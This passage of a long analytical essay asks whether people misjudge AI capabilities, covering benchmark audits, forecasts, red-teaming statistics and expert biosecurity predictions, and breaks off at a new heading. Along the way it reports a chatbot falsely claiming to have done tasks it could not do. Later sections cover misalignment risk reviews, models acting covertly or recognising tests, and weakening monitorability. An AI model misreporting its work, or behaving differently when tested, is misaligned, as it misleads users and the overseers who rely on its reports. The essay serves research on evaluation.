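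Records of real conversations show what people ask when no researcher gives them a task. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming with a free chatbot that could only read and write text. In 450 of them (about 4%), the user asked for something that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked, such as opening a web page, running code or remembering an earlier conversation.

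These users seem to have overestimated the chatbot, and its replies often did little to correct them. It explicitly refused in only a minority of cases, and sometimes falsely claimed to have done what the user wanted. A person who pastes in a link and gets a plausible but made-up summary may become more convinced that the chatbot can read web pages.

O'Brien and colleagues can't tell how many of the 450 users were mistaken and how many were deliberately testing the chatbot. The logs also show only misunderstandings that lead to a request, so this method would miss most underestimation. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot can't do something will probably never ask it to. This omission may matter more now, because the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and many assistants have since gained web search and the ability to run code. A user who learned the old limits may now expect too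 little.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared programmers' beliefs about AI with measured results on tasks the programmers had chosen themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a trial with 16 programmers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it.

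The programmers misjudged how much the tools helped them, not necessarily what the tools could do. A tool can write good code and still slow down an expert who has to explain the task and check the result. Choosing the tasks did not prevent this mistake, because the programmers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, an interviewer never hears how somebody would have answered a different question.

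The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR began a follow-up in August 2025. Its 2026 report estimated that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. But 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If these were the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, the trial underestimated how much AI helped. In this case, people's control over the tasks distorted the measurement, and the programmers who held tasks back knew something about the missing data that the researchers did not.

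## Do benchmark authors misjudge the models they test?

Unlike chat users, benchmark authors usually have a record of how many questions they rejected. They can also give every model the same tasks. But their choices can still push a score well below or above what a model can do. Researchers have measured several of these distortions, but they have rarely asked benchmark authors what they expected of a model and then checked whether they were right. So there is much more evidence that benchmarks have faults than that their authors misjudge models.

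### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, when the best models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU. HLE has 2,500 very hard academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used adversarial filtering to select the questions.

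A contributor entered a question, its answer and an explanation, and software put the question to several leading models. A question with a short written answer went to human review only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go to review if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve these questions, and the organisers and reviewers chose the final set.

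About four in five attempts to stump the models failed, so contributors often couldn't tell in advance which questions the models would get wrong. That doesn't necessarily mean they underrated the models, since trying a question took little effort and some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

At launch, the models got these scores:

| Model | Used to select the questions? | Score |
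|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Filtering questions can make the models used to select them look worse than equally good models. There is little sign of that here, since Grok 2 was not used to select questions and still scored only 3.0%. The questions were hard for that whole generation of models.

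But the launch scores could not show how far the models were from passing, because a model scores zero on a question whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was scoring about 40% on the text questions.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch were "partially by design". They also take the scores as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts, which is harder to justify. Every question had to be one that the models got wrong, with no requirement that a panel of people get it wrong too. The experts seem to know all 2,500 answers only because each contributor had to answer only their own questions. The nearly 1,000 questioners share the same role-conferred advantage that misled observers of the quiz game.

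Authors can also filter questions by hand. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics workshop where a question qualified if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Many contributors revised their questions after reading the models' replies, even when the questions had already qualified. Some revisions probably made the questions harder, but others corrected mistakes, since contributors sometimes changed their own answers too.

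### Audits of the answers

Questions with a wrong answer in the key easily pass an adversarial filter. HLE's reviewers were unlikely to catch all such errors, since the organisers did not expect them to verify explanations that would take more than five minutes to check.

After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full. In their final estimate, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For a set of questions on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, had estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers.

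Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They combined checks by outside specialists with repeated attempts by leading models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up almost three-quarters of the exam, but not all of those questions had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

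Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer the team had revised, and by an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38 points on the revised questions and 10 points overall, from 33% to 43%. If the revised questions account for the whole gain, they must make up about a quarter of the exam.

After the corrections, the seven models in the team's results ranked in the same order as before, except that two no longer tied. So the faulty questions made all the models look weaker but did little to distort comparisons between them.

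Correcting the answer key also changed how overconfident the models seemed. Phan and colleagues had noticed that models gave wrong answers with great confidence, and concluded that the models failed to recognise their limits. Zhai and colleagues measured the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For GPT-5.2, this mismatch fell from 63 to 28 points on the revised questions. Part of its apparent overconfidence was therefore justified confidence in correct answers that the key had marked wrong.

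The Alibaba figures may overstate the damage, though. The team used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so it was more likely to notice errors in the answer key that models disagreed with than errors the models also made. Clearer wording may also have made some questions easier.

Programming tests have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix 500 reported faults in real open-source software, and automatic tests check the code. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removing those with obvious problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

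The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that a programmer could reasonably have handled differently. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the instructions, so a model that solved the problem using another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. The other seven had various faults.

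OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 had struggled with, where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. At the time, the best model was failing 19.1% of the benchmark. Faulty tasks could explain most of those failures, but the audit doesn't show which tasks that model failed.

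OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, shows the largest gap between what benchmark authors believed about their answers and what a later review found. Its problems range from undergraduate to research level. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but after a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors that needed correcting.

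In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revised version released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Some of the corrections may have been small, but the original estimate was clearly much too low.

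Unlike the questioners in the quiz game, authors of research-level tests can easily be wrong about the answers to their own questions.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sometimes a task has no correct answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together.

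On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent their scores from falling to zero. The researchers concluded that these models had fundamental limits and did not reason in a general way.

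Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, soon posted a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus named as co-author. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple's researchers had used these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Because a program checked the moves, the researchers could set a puzzle without knowing a solution.

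The reply also argued that models had run out of space for their answers on the Tower of Hanoi. Moving *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At about ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, a full answer for fifteen disks would need over 300,000 tokens, but the models were limited to about 64,000. A score of zero on the largest puzzles is therefore not evidence about reasoning.

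Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. The argument about space also doesn't explain all the failures, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. Strict marking may explain part of this collapse, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in 36% of attempts, and one that is 99% reliable would almost never finish. But strict marking doesn't explain why, as Apple's researchers found, one model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in River Crossing.

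In a reply, Lawsen reported that models could write a short program to print the solution for fifteen disks. This avoids the limit on output length, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model might have memorized it.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They also let models work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages so that length was no longer a problem, but the models still went wrong at around eight disks.

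The finding that held up is that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given the method. The zeros on impossible puzzles were not evidence of what the models could do. Failing to list a thousand moves without a mistake doesn't show that a model can't reason, since most people would probably make a mistake too.

A few years earlier, Samuel Bowman of New York University warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that the effort to counter hype had led some researchers to exaggerate models' weaknesses. They cited failures of old models as if these applied to current ones, or treated a low score on deliberately difficult examples as evidence that a model couldn't do the task at all. Bowman feared that this would damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for the harm that more capable systems might do. The models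 he discussed are now out of date, but his objection to reading low scores on deliberately difficult examples this way also applies to the launch scores of HLE.

### What authors expected and what happened

Forecasts are another way to check whether authors underestimate models, but they depend on judging both what models can do now and how quickly they will improve. A forecast can therefore be wrong even when the forecaster knows exactly what today's models can do.

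When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. The paper presenting the test, by Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, included interviews with prominent mathematicians who had looked at some of the hardest problems. Terence Tao thought these would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers said that getting even one right would be well beyond what models could do at the time.

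Gowers's description of the 2024 models seems to have been roughly right, but progress was faster than Tao predicted. Epoch added the research-level Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best score on it was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and OpenAI describes the tier as saturated in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Those two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the problem set, because the June 2026 revision corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. But the revision can't explain much of the rise. Even if the earlier model had solved none of those 19, its score on the other 31 would have been only about 8%.

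Faulty problems matter more when scores are higher. In October 2025, Epoch published a newsletter titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models" (listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*). If all the problems that Epoch later corrected or removed had wrong answers in the key, even a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the version then in use. Some problems that seemed out of reach may therefore have been impossible to get right because the key was wrong.

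Other forecasters also expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

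Forecasters in one survey did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports predictions from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter or followers of its publisher on social media. Half expected AI to match human workers at every task by 2030. The organisers of HLE also wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% on the benchmark by the end of 2025. The table compares these forecasts with the results.

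| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by about 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who notes that formal validation of the result could take several years |
| Organisers of HLE, 2025 | Over 50% on HLE was plausible by the end of 2025 | About 40% for the best model in Alibaba's early 2026 comparison, or 48% with corrected questions |
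| 421 survey participants, around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

The organisers of HLE, if anything, slightly overestimated how fast scores would rise, although some systems with access to search and other tools did better than the models in Alibaba's comparison. Outside specialists wrote most of the questions, and nobody seems to have collected their forecasts.

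Todd doesn't score benchmark authors as a separate group either. To find out whether writing questions makes people underestimate models, researchers would need predictions about the same test, made on the same date, from authors and from equally expert people who wrote no questions. Without that comparison, they can't attribute an author's mistake to writing the questions. Tao expected slow progress, but so did most of the AI researchers in the survey, and they hadn't recently been looking at problems that models failed.

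Todd blames his errors on doubting that a recent acceleration would last and on misreading how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone can make these mistakes, whether or not they have written a test.

A forecast can also be wrong because the test is faulty. The 421 participants expected the best model to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks were responsible, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. The participants may have judged the models quite well but trusted the benchmark too much.

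### Scores that flatter models

Faulty answer keys and adversarial filters lower scores, but other features of a benchmark can raise them. One is contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its tasks come from public software projects and the original fixes are online.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that a model could give only if it had been trained on the task. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

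GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software.

SWE-bench Verified had faults that pushed scores in opposite directions. Its tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look weaker, while remembered answers helped models pass tests they should have had little chance of passing. OpenAI doesn't estimate the net effect. A score of 80% could therefore be too low for a model that had never seen the tasks and too high for one that had.

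Unpublished questions are better protected from contamination. HLE's organisers published 2,500 questions but kept another set private to check whether models had learned the public ones. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. Contamination could still have raised later scores on the public set, and the Alibaba study doesn't separate this effect from real improvement.

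Benchmarks also tend to include work that is easy to mark. HLE bans open-ended questions, and FrontierMath's problems have answers that a program can check. HLE says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not be enough to show that a model could do research on its own.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed all the tests written by the projects' own programmers, but none of the code METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project as it was. Even the code that passed would have needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, because it often lacked proper tests or documentation or was poorly written.

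The study was small, the model is now old, and clearer instructions might have fixed some of the problems. But the study found a different kind of error from the ones in OpenAI's audit. The SWE-bench tests rejected some code that worked, while METR's tests accepted code that a programmer couldn't use without further work. Someone who took the 38% as the share of jobs the agent could finish would have badly overestimated the agent.

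Newer models can also do well on benchmarks and less well at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. That standard may be high, and work that falls short of it can still be useful. But the two models' high ranking is a poor guide to whether they could do those jobs unaided.

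*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its writer gave o3-mini mathematics problems and found it less capable than people had expected after OpenAI announced an early score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Other people with a background in mathematics reported the same.

The writer accepts that elicitation could explain the difference. OpenAI seems to have given its models more time, tools and sometimes several attempts, while the writer used an ordinary chat window and tried each problem only a few times. If so, the announced score may have measured capability fairly but been a misleading guide to what an ordinary user would see.

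### What authors and developers want from a score

Test authors have good reasons to want a hard test. If every model scores 95%, the test can't show which is best, and people soon stop using it. HLE's organisers also offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Only questions that the models got wrong could qualify.

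These rewards should lead to low scores at launch, and to more errors in the answer key that count against models than in their favour. HLE fits both predictions, but so would a test by people who only wanted to measure very capable models and made ordinary mistakes. An author who wants a hard test doesn't necessarily have a low opinion of the models, and one who rejects thousands of questions because models can answer them has seen plenty of evidence of what models can do.

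Developers use high scores to advertise new models, so one would expect their own tests to give better results than independent ones. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath while Epoch reported only 11%. Better elicitation could explain this gap without any dishonesty. The commenter also suspected that OpenAI was improving its models with this test in mind, but gave no direct evidence.

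Developers also have more reason to look for test faults that lower their models' scores than for faults that raise them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks its model had struggled with, and Alibaba, which also develops models, found errors in HLE that had held scores down. Their corrections may be right, but if auditors mainly examine failures, they will miss tasks that models passed with bad work. OpenAI did report contamination in its own models, which made its past scores look less impressive, so self-interest doesn't explain everything it published.

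Guesses about incentives can also be wrong. Some of the 421 forecasters thought developers would hesitate to report high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because these might attract attention from regulators or the public. The median forecast was 62%, but the best published score was 82%.

A developer can benefit from both a hard test and a high score on it. OpenAI supported the creation of FrontierMath. Models at first solved almost none of its problems, which made OpenAI's later scores more impressive.

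## What can a red-teamer's results show about capability?

A red-teamer who finds an input that makes a model fail has shown that the failure can happen, but usually not how often. People who overlook this may take one striking failure as a sign that the model is generally poor, or an unsuccessful search for a dangerous skill as a sign that the model lacks it.

### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

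If a model gives a bad answer to 0.5% of requests and a tester sends it 1,000 independent requests, the chance of seeing no bad answers is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The tester will therefore see at least one bad answer about 99.3% of the time.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests to one of two models, the first of which fails 0.5% of the time and the second half the time. Both models are almost certain to fail at least once, so learning that the tester found a failure hardly helps to tell them apart. Someone who thought either model equally likely to be the one on test should raise the probability that it was the worse one from 50% to only 50.2%. The number of failures would settle the question, since the tester should expect about five from the first model and 500 from the second, but a screenshot of one bad answer doesn't include that number.

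Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get a model to do something dangerous and never succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. A higher chance would make 300 failures even less likely, so the upper 95% bound on the chance of success is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound. After 3,000 attempts without a success, it would be about 0.1%.

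A persistent person may succeed even when the bound is low. If the true chance were 1% per attempt, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once 63% of the time. At 0.1%, the figure would still be about 10%.

### Why a real search breaks both calculations

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Red-teamers violate both assumptions because they choose each attempt by hand and learn from the last one, dropping ideas that don't work and pursuing those that look promising.

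Suppose users make 200 kinds of request equally often, and the model always fails one kind and never fails the others. A tester who picks kinds at random needs 200 attempts on average to find the one that fails. If the tester then tries 100 small variations on that request and the model fails them all, the tester will have recorded 101 failures in 300 attempts, or 34%, although the model fails only 0.5% of users' requests.

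Repetition also weakens the evidence from an unsuccessful search. Suppose 1% of approaches always work and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 different approaches, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding one that works. A tester who tries three approaches 100 times each has only a 3% chance, because the repeats add nothing. If all three fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of approaches that work is 63%, compared with 1% if 300 different approaches fail.

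Testers will also miss a skill that appears only on a subject they never raise, no matter how many attempts they make. Like the students who chose interview questions to fit the trait they were testing for, a red-teamer who expects one weakness may hardly look for others.

Kaur distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data would close from those it wouldn't. More independent attempts would lower the 1% bound, but more variations on the same three ideas would not. Kaur also cites Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to misbehave. They concluded that the conditions for comparing these rates between systems are rarely met. One model's 34% might come from a tester who had already found a weakness, and another model's 1% from a tester who was still looking for one.

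Some red-teaming is mainly meant to collect examples of bad behaviour, not to produce a rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) acknowledges that its approach, based on measurement theory, is less suited to this kind of exercise. It also quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

### When one failure looks like general weakness

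A rare failure can still be important. If a model gets a million requests a day and fails 0.5% of them, it gives 5,000 bad answers a day, and its developer has good reason to fix the problem. But the other 995,000 answers are fine, so someone who reads about one of the failures and decides that the model is useless for ordinary work has mistaken its worst answers for its typical ones. As with adversarial filtering, people saw the failure only because somebody had searched for failures.

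Knowing how long the search took can help correct this mistake. A failure on a tester's first ordinary request suggests a much higher failure rate than one a team found after weeks of trying.

Findings also go out of date. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that models and the products built on them often change after a red-teaming exercise. A reader may therefore believe a model still has a fault that the developer has fixed, or trust a clean result from before an update that introduced a new fault.

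### When a failed search looks like a missing skill

Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low. Testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attempts they make and what tools the model can use.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures how much one part of elicitation, the amount of computing a model may use on a task, affects its score. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave six models from 2025 and 2026 much larger computing budgets than usual, measured in tokens, and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table shows how much their scores rose beyond the usual budget.

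| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks done by typed commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

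The two large gains are uncertain because the spread the researchers report around each is nearly as large as the gain itself. They also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two problems per model.

The scoring was also generous, because a task with a right-or-wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was right. In half the runs, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone who doesn't know the answer to an exam question can't give such feedback, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use. But someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, and so can give the model this feedback.

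The gains on the two programming tests may be small because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra computing doesn't always reveal hidden skill, and a low score is better evidence of a real limit once more effort no longer raises it.

Extra computing made a large difference in tests of hacking skills, which matter more to red-teamers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for about 8% of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens. The institute also estimates each model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have estimated one recent model's horizon at about 40 minutes, but with 50 million tokens it rose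 to about 4 hours.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest ones first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI has given two estimates of how long it would take a human expert, 14 hours and 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on that test and a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and required no special technical skill from the person running the model. With 10 million tokens, the best model on the company network averaged 9.8 steps, but the best single run by any model reached 22. A later model, Mythos Preview, was the first to complete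 both attacks.

A larger computing budget can also make AI seem to improve faster, because newer models make better use of it. AISI found that, among models from the past year, time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks grew about 60% faster when it estimated them with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the budget fixed to make comparisons fair may therefore underestimate newer models by more than older ones.

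These studies varied the budget but not who chose the tasks, and they didn't record what testers believed. AISI, at least, doesn't seem to have misled itself, since it says that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple software set-up make its results understate what models can do. It keeps the limit because models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. A reader who sees only the resulting figure could still mistake it for the most the model can do.

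### What experts expected in virology

In one clear case from biology, experts underestimated how soon models would acquire a potentially dangerous skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to solve problems with virology experiments.

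*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect a model to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. When the researchers tested models against virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The mistake affects estimates of danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. An expert who believed AI was years away from doing so would have relied on the lower figure when their own reasoning supported the higher one.

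The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that experts are underestimating what current models can do. That is plausible, but the forecasts also depended on how fast respondents expected models to improve. The institute did not ask them to test a model first, so the study doesn't show whether choosing the questions affected their judgment. The forecasting specialists were also too cautious, which suggests that subject expertise was not the only cause of the mistake.

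A later study found the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters expected and what happened.

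| | Completed all three main tasks with internet only | Completed all three main tasks with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But with four successes out of 77, the true success rate with language models is unlikely to be above about 13%, far below the median forecast of 27%.

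The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They also greatly overestimated how well novices would do without a language model, so part of their error came from misjudging the novices rather than the AI. Someone who already does a task easily may forget how hard it is for a beginner, much as the people tapping out songs misjudged how hard the songs were to recognize.

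The two results are compatible. In the first study, researchers put well-formed questions to a model and compared its answers with those of experts. In the trial, novices had to work out what to ask, recognise a good answer and carry out the work by hand. A red-teamer who is also a biologist may get an impressive answer from a model because of their own knowledge, and so overestimate how much the model would help someone without that knowledge. The same red-teamer may also underestimate what the model can answer by giving up too early.

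### What is known about red-teamers' own judgments

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming exercises, or on how to assess the results. Two teams could therefore test the same model and report different failures without either being wrong.

Red-teamers may not fully control the test either. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, finds that workplace dynamics influence which targets and strategies teams choose and what resources they get. One participant recalled that "they ordered us to halt the attacks" because people in the organisation wanted the defenders to win. If a manager ends the search early, that decision is part of the reason the team found no further failures.

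None of these findings measures whether red-teamers overestimate or underestimate what models can do. Their work could plausibly push their opinions either way. Collecting a model's worst answers every day might make them think poorly of it. But they also see many of their attempts fail, and when they do get a model to carry out a difficult and dangerous task, they have watched it do something impressive.

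### How outside reviewers handle limited evidence

Developers use red-teaming and other tests to argue that their models are safe enough to release, and outside reviewers sometimes check those arguments. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a reviewer can agree with a conclusion without accepting that the evidence proves it.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence that appeared after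 the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field.

That November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered newer models, this time with extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

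*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), done for METR in October, examined a different danger, that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

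Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because their agreement depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, it would be much weaker if Anthropic had underestimated what its models could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

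The setter also has less control when a model recognises a test, because the model may then behave differently. Another limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

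## Does the person asking judge better than someone who only reads the transcript?

Most people who see a red-teaming report or a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake took no part in the conversation. In the quiz game, such observers judged less accurately than the questioners, so readers might also judge a model less accurately than the person who questioned it. Researchers have compared the two roles in Turing tests with a model as the answerer, but the judges in these tests decide whether the answerer is a person or a machine, not how capable it is.

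### The same conversations, judged three ways

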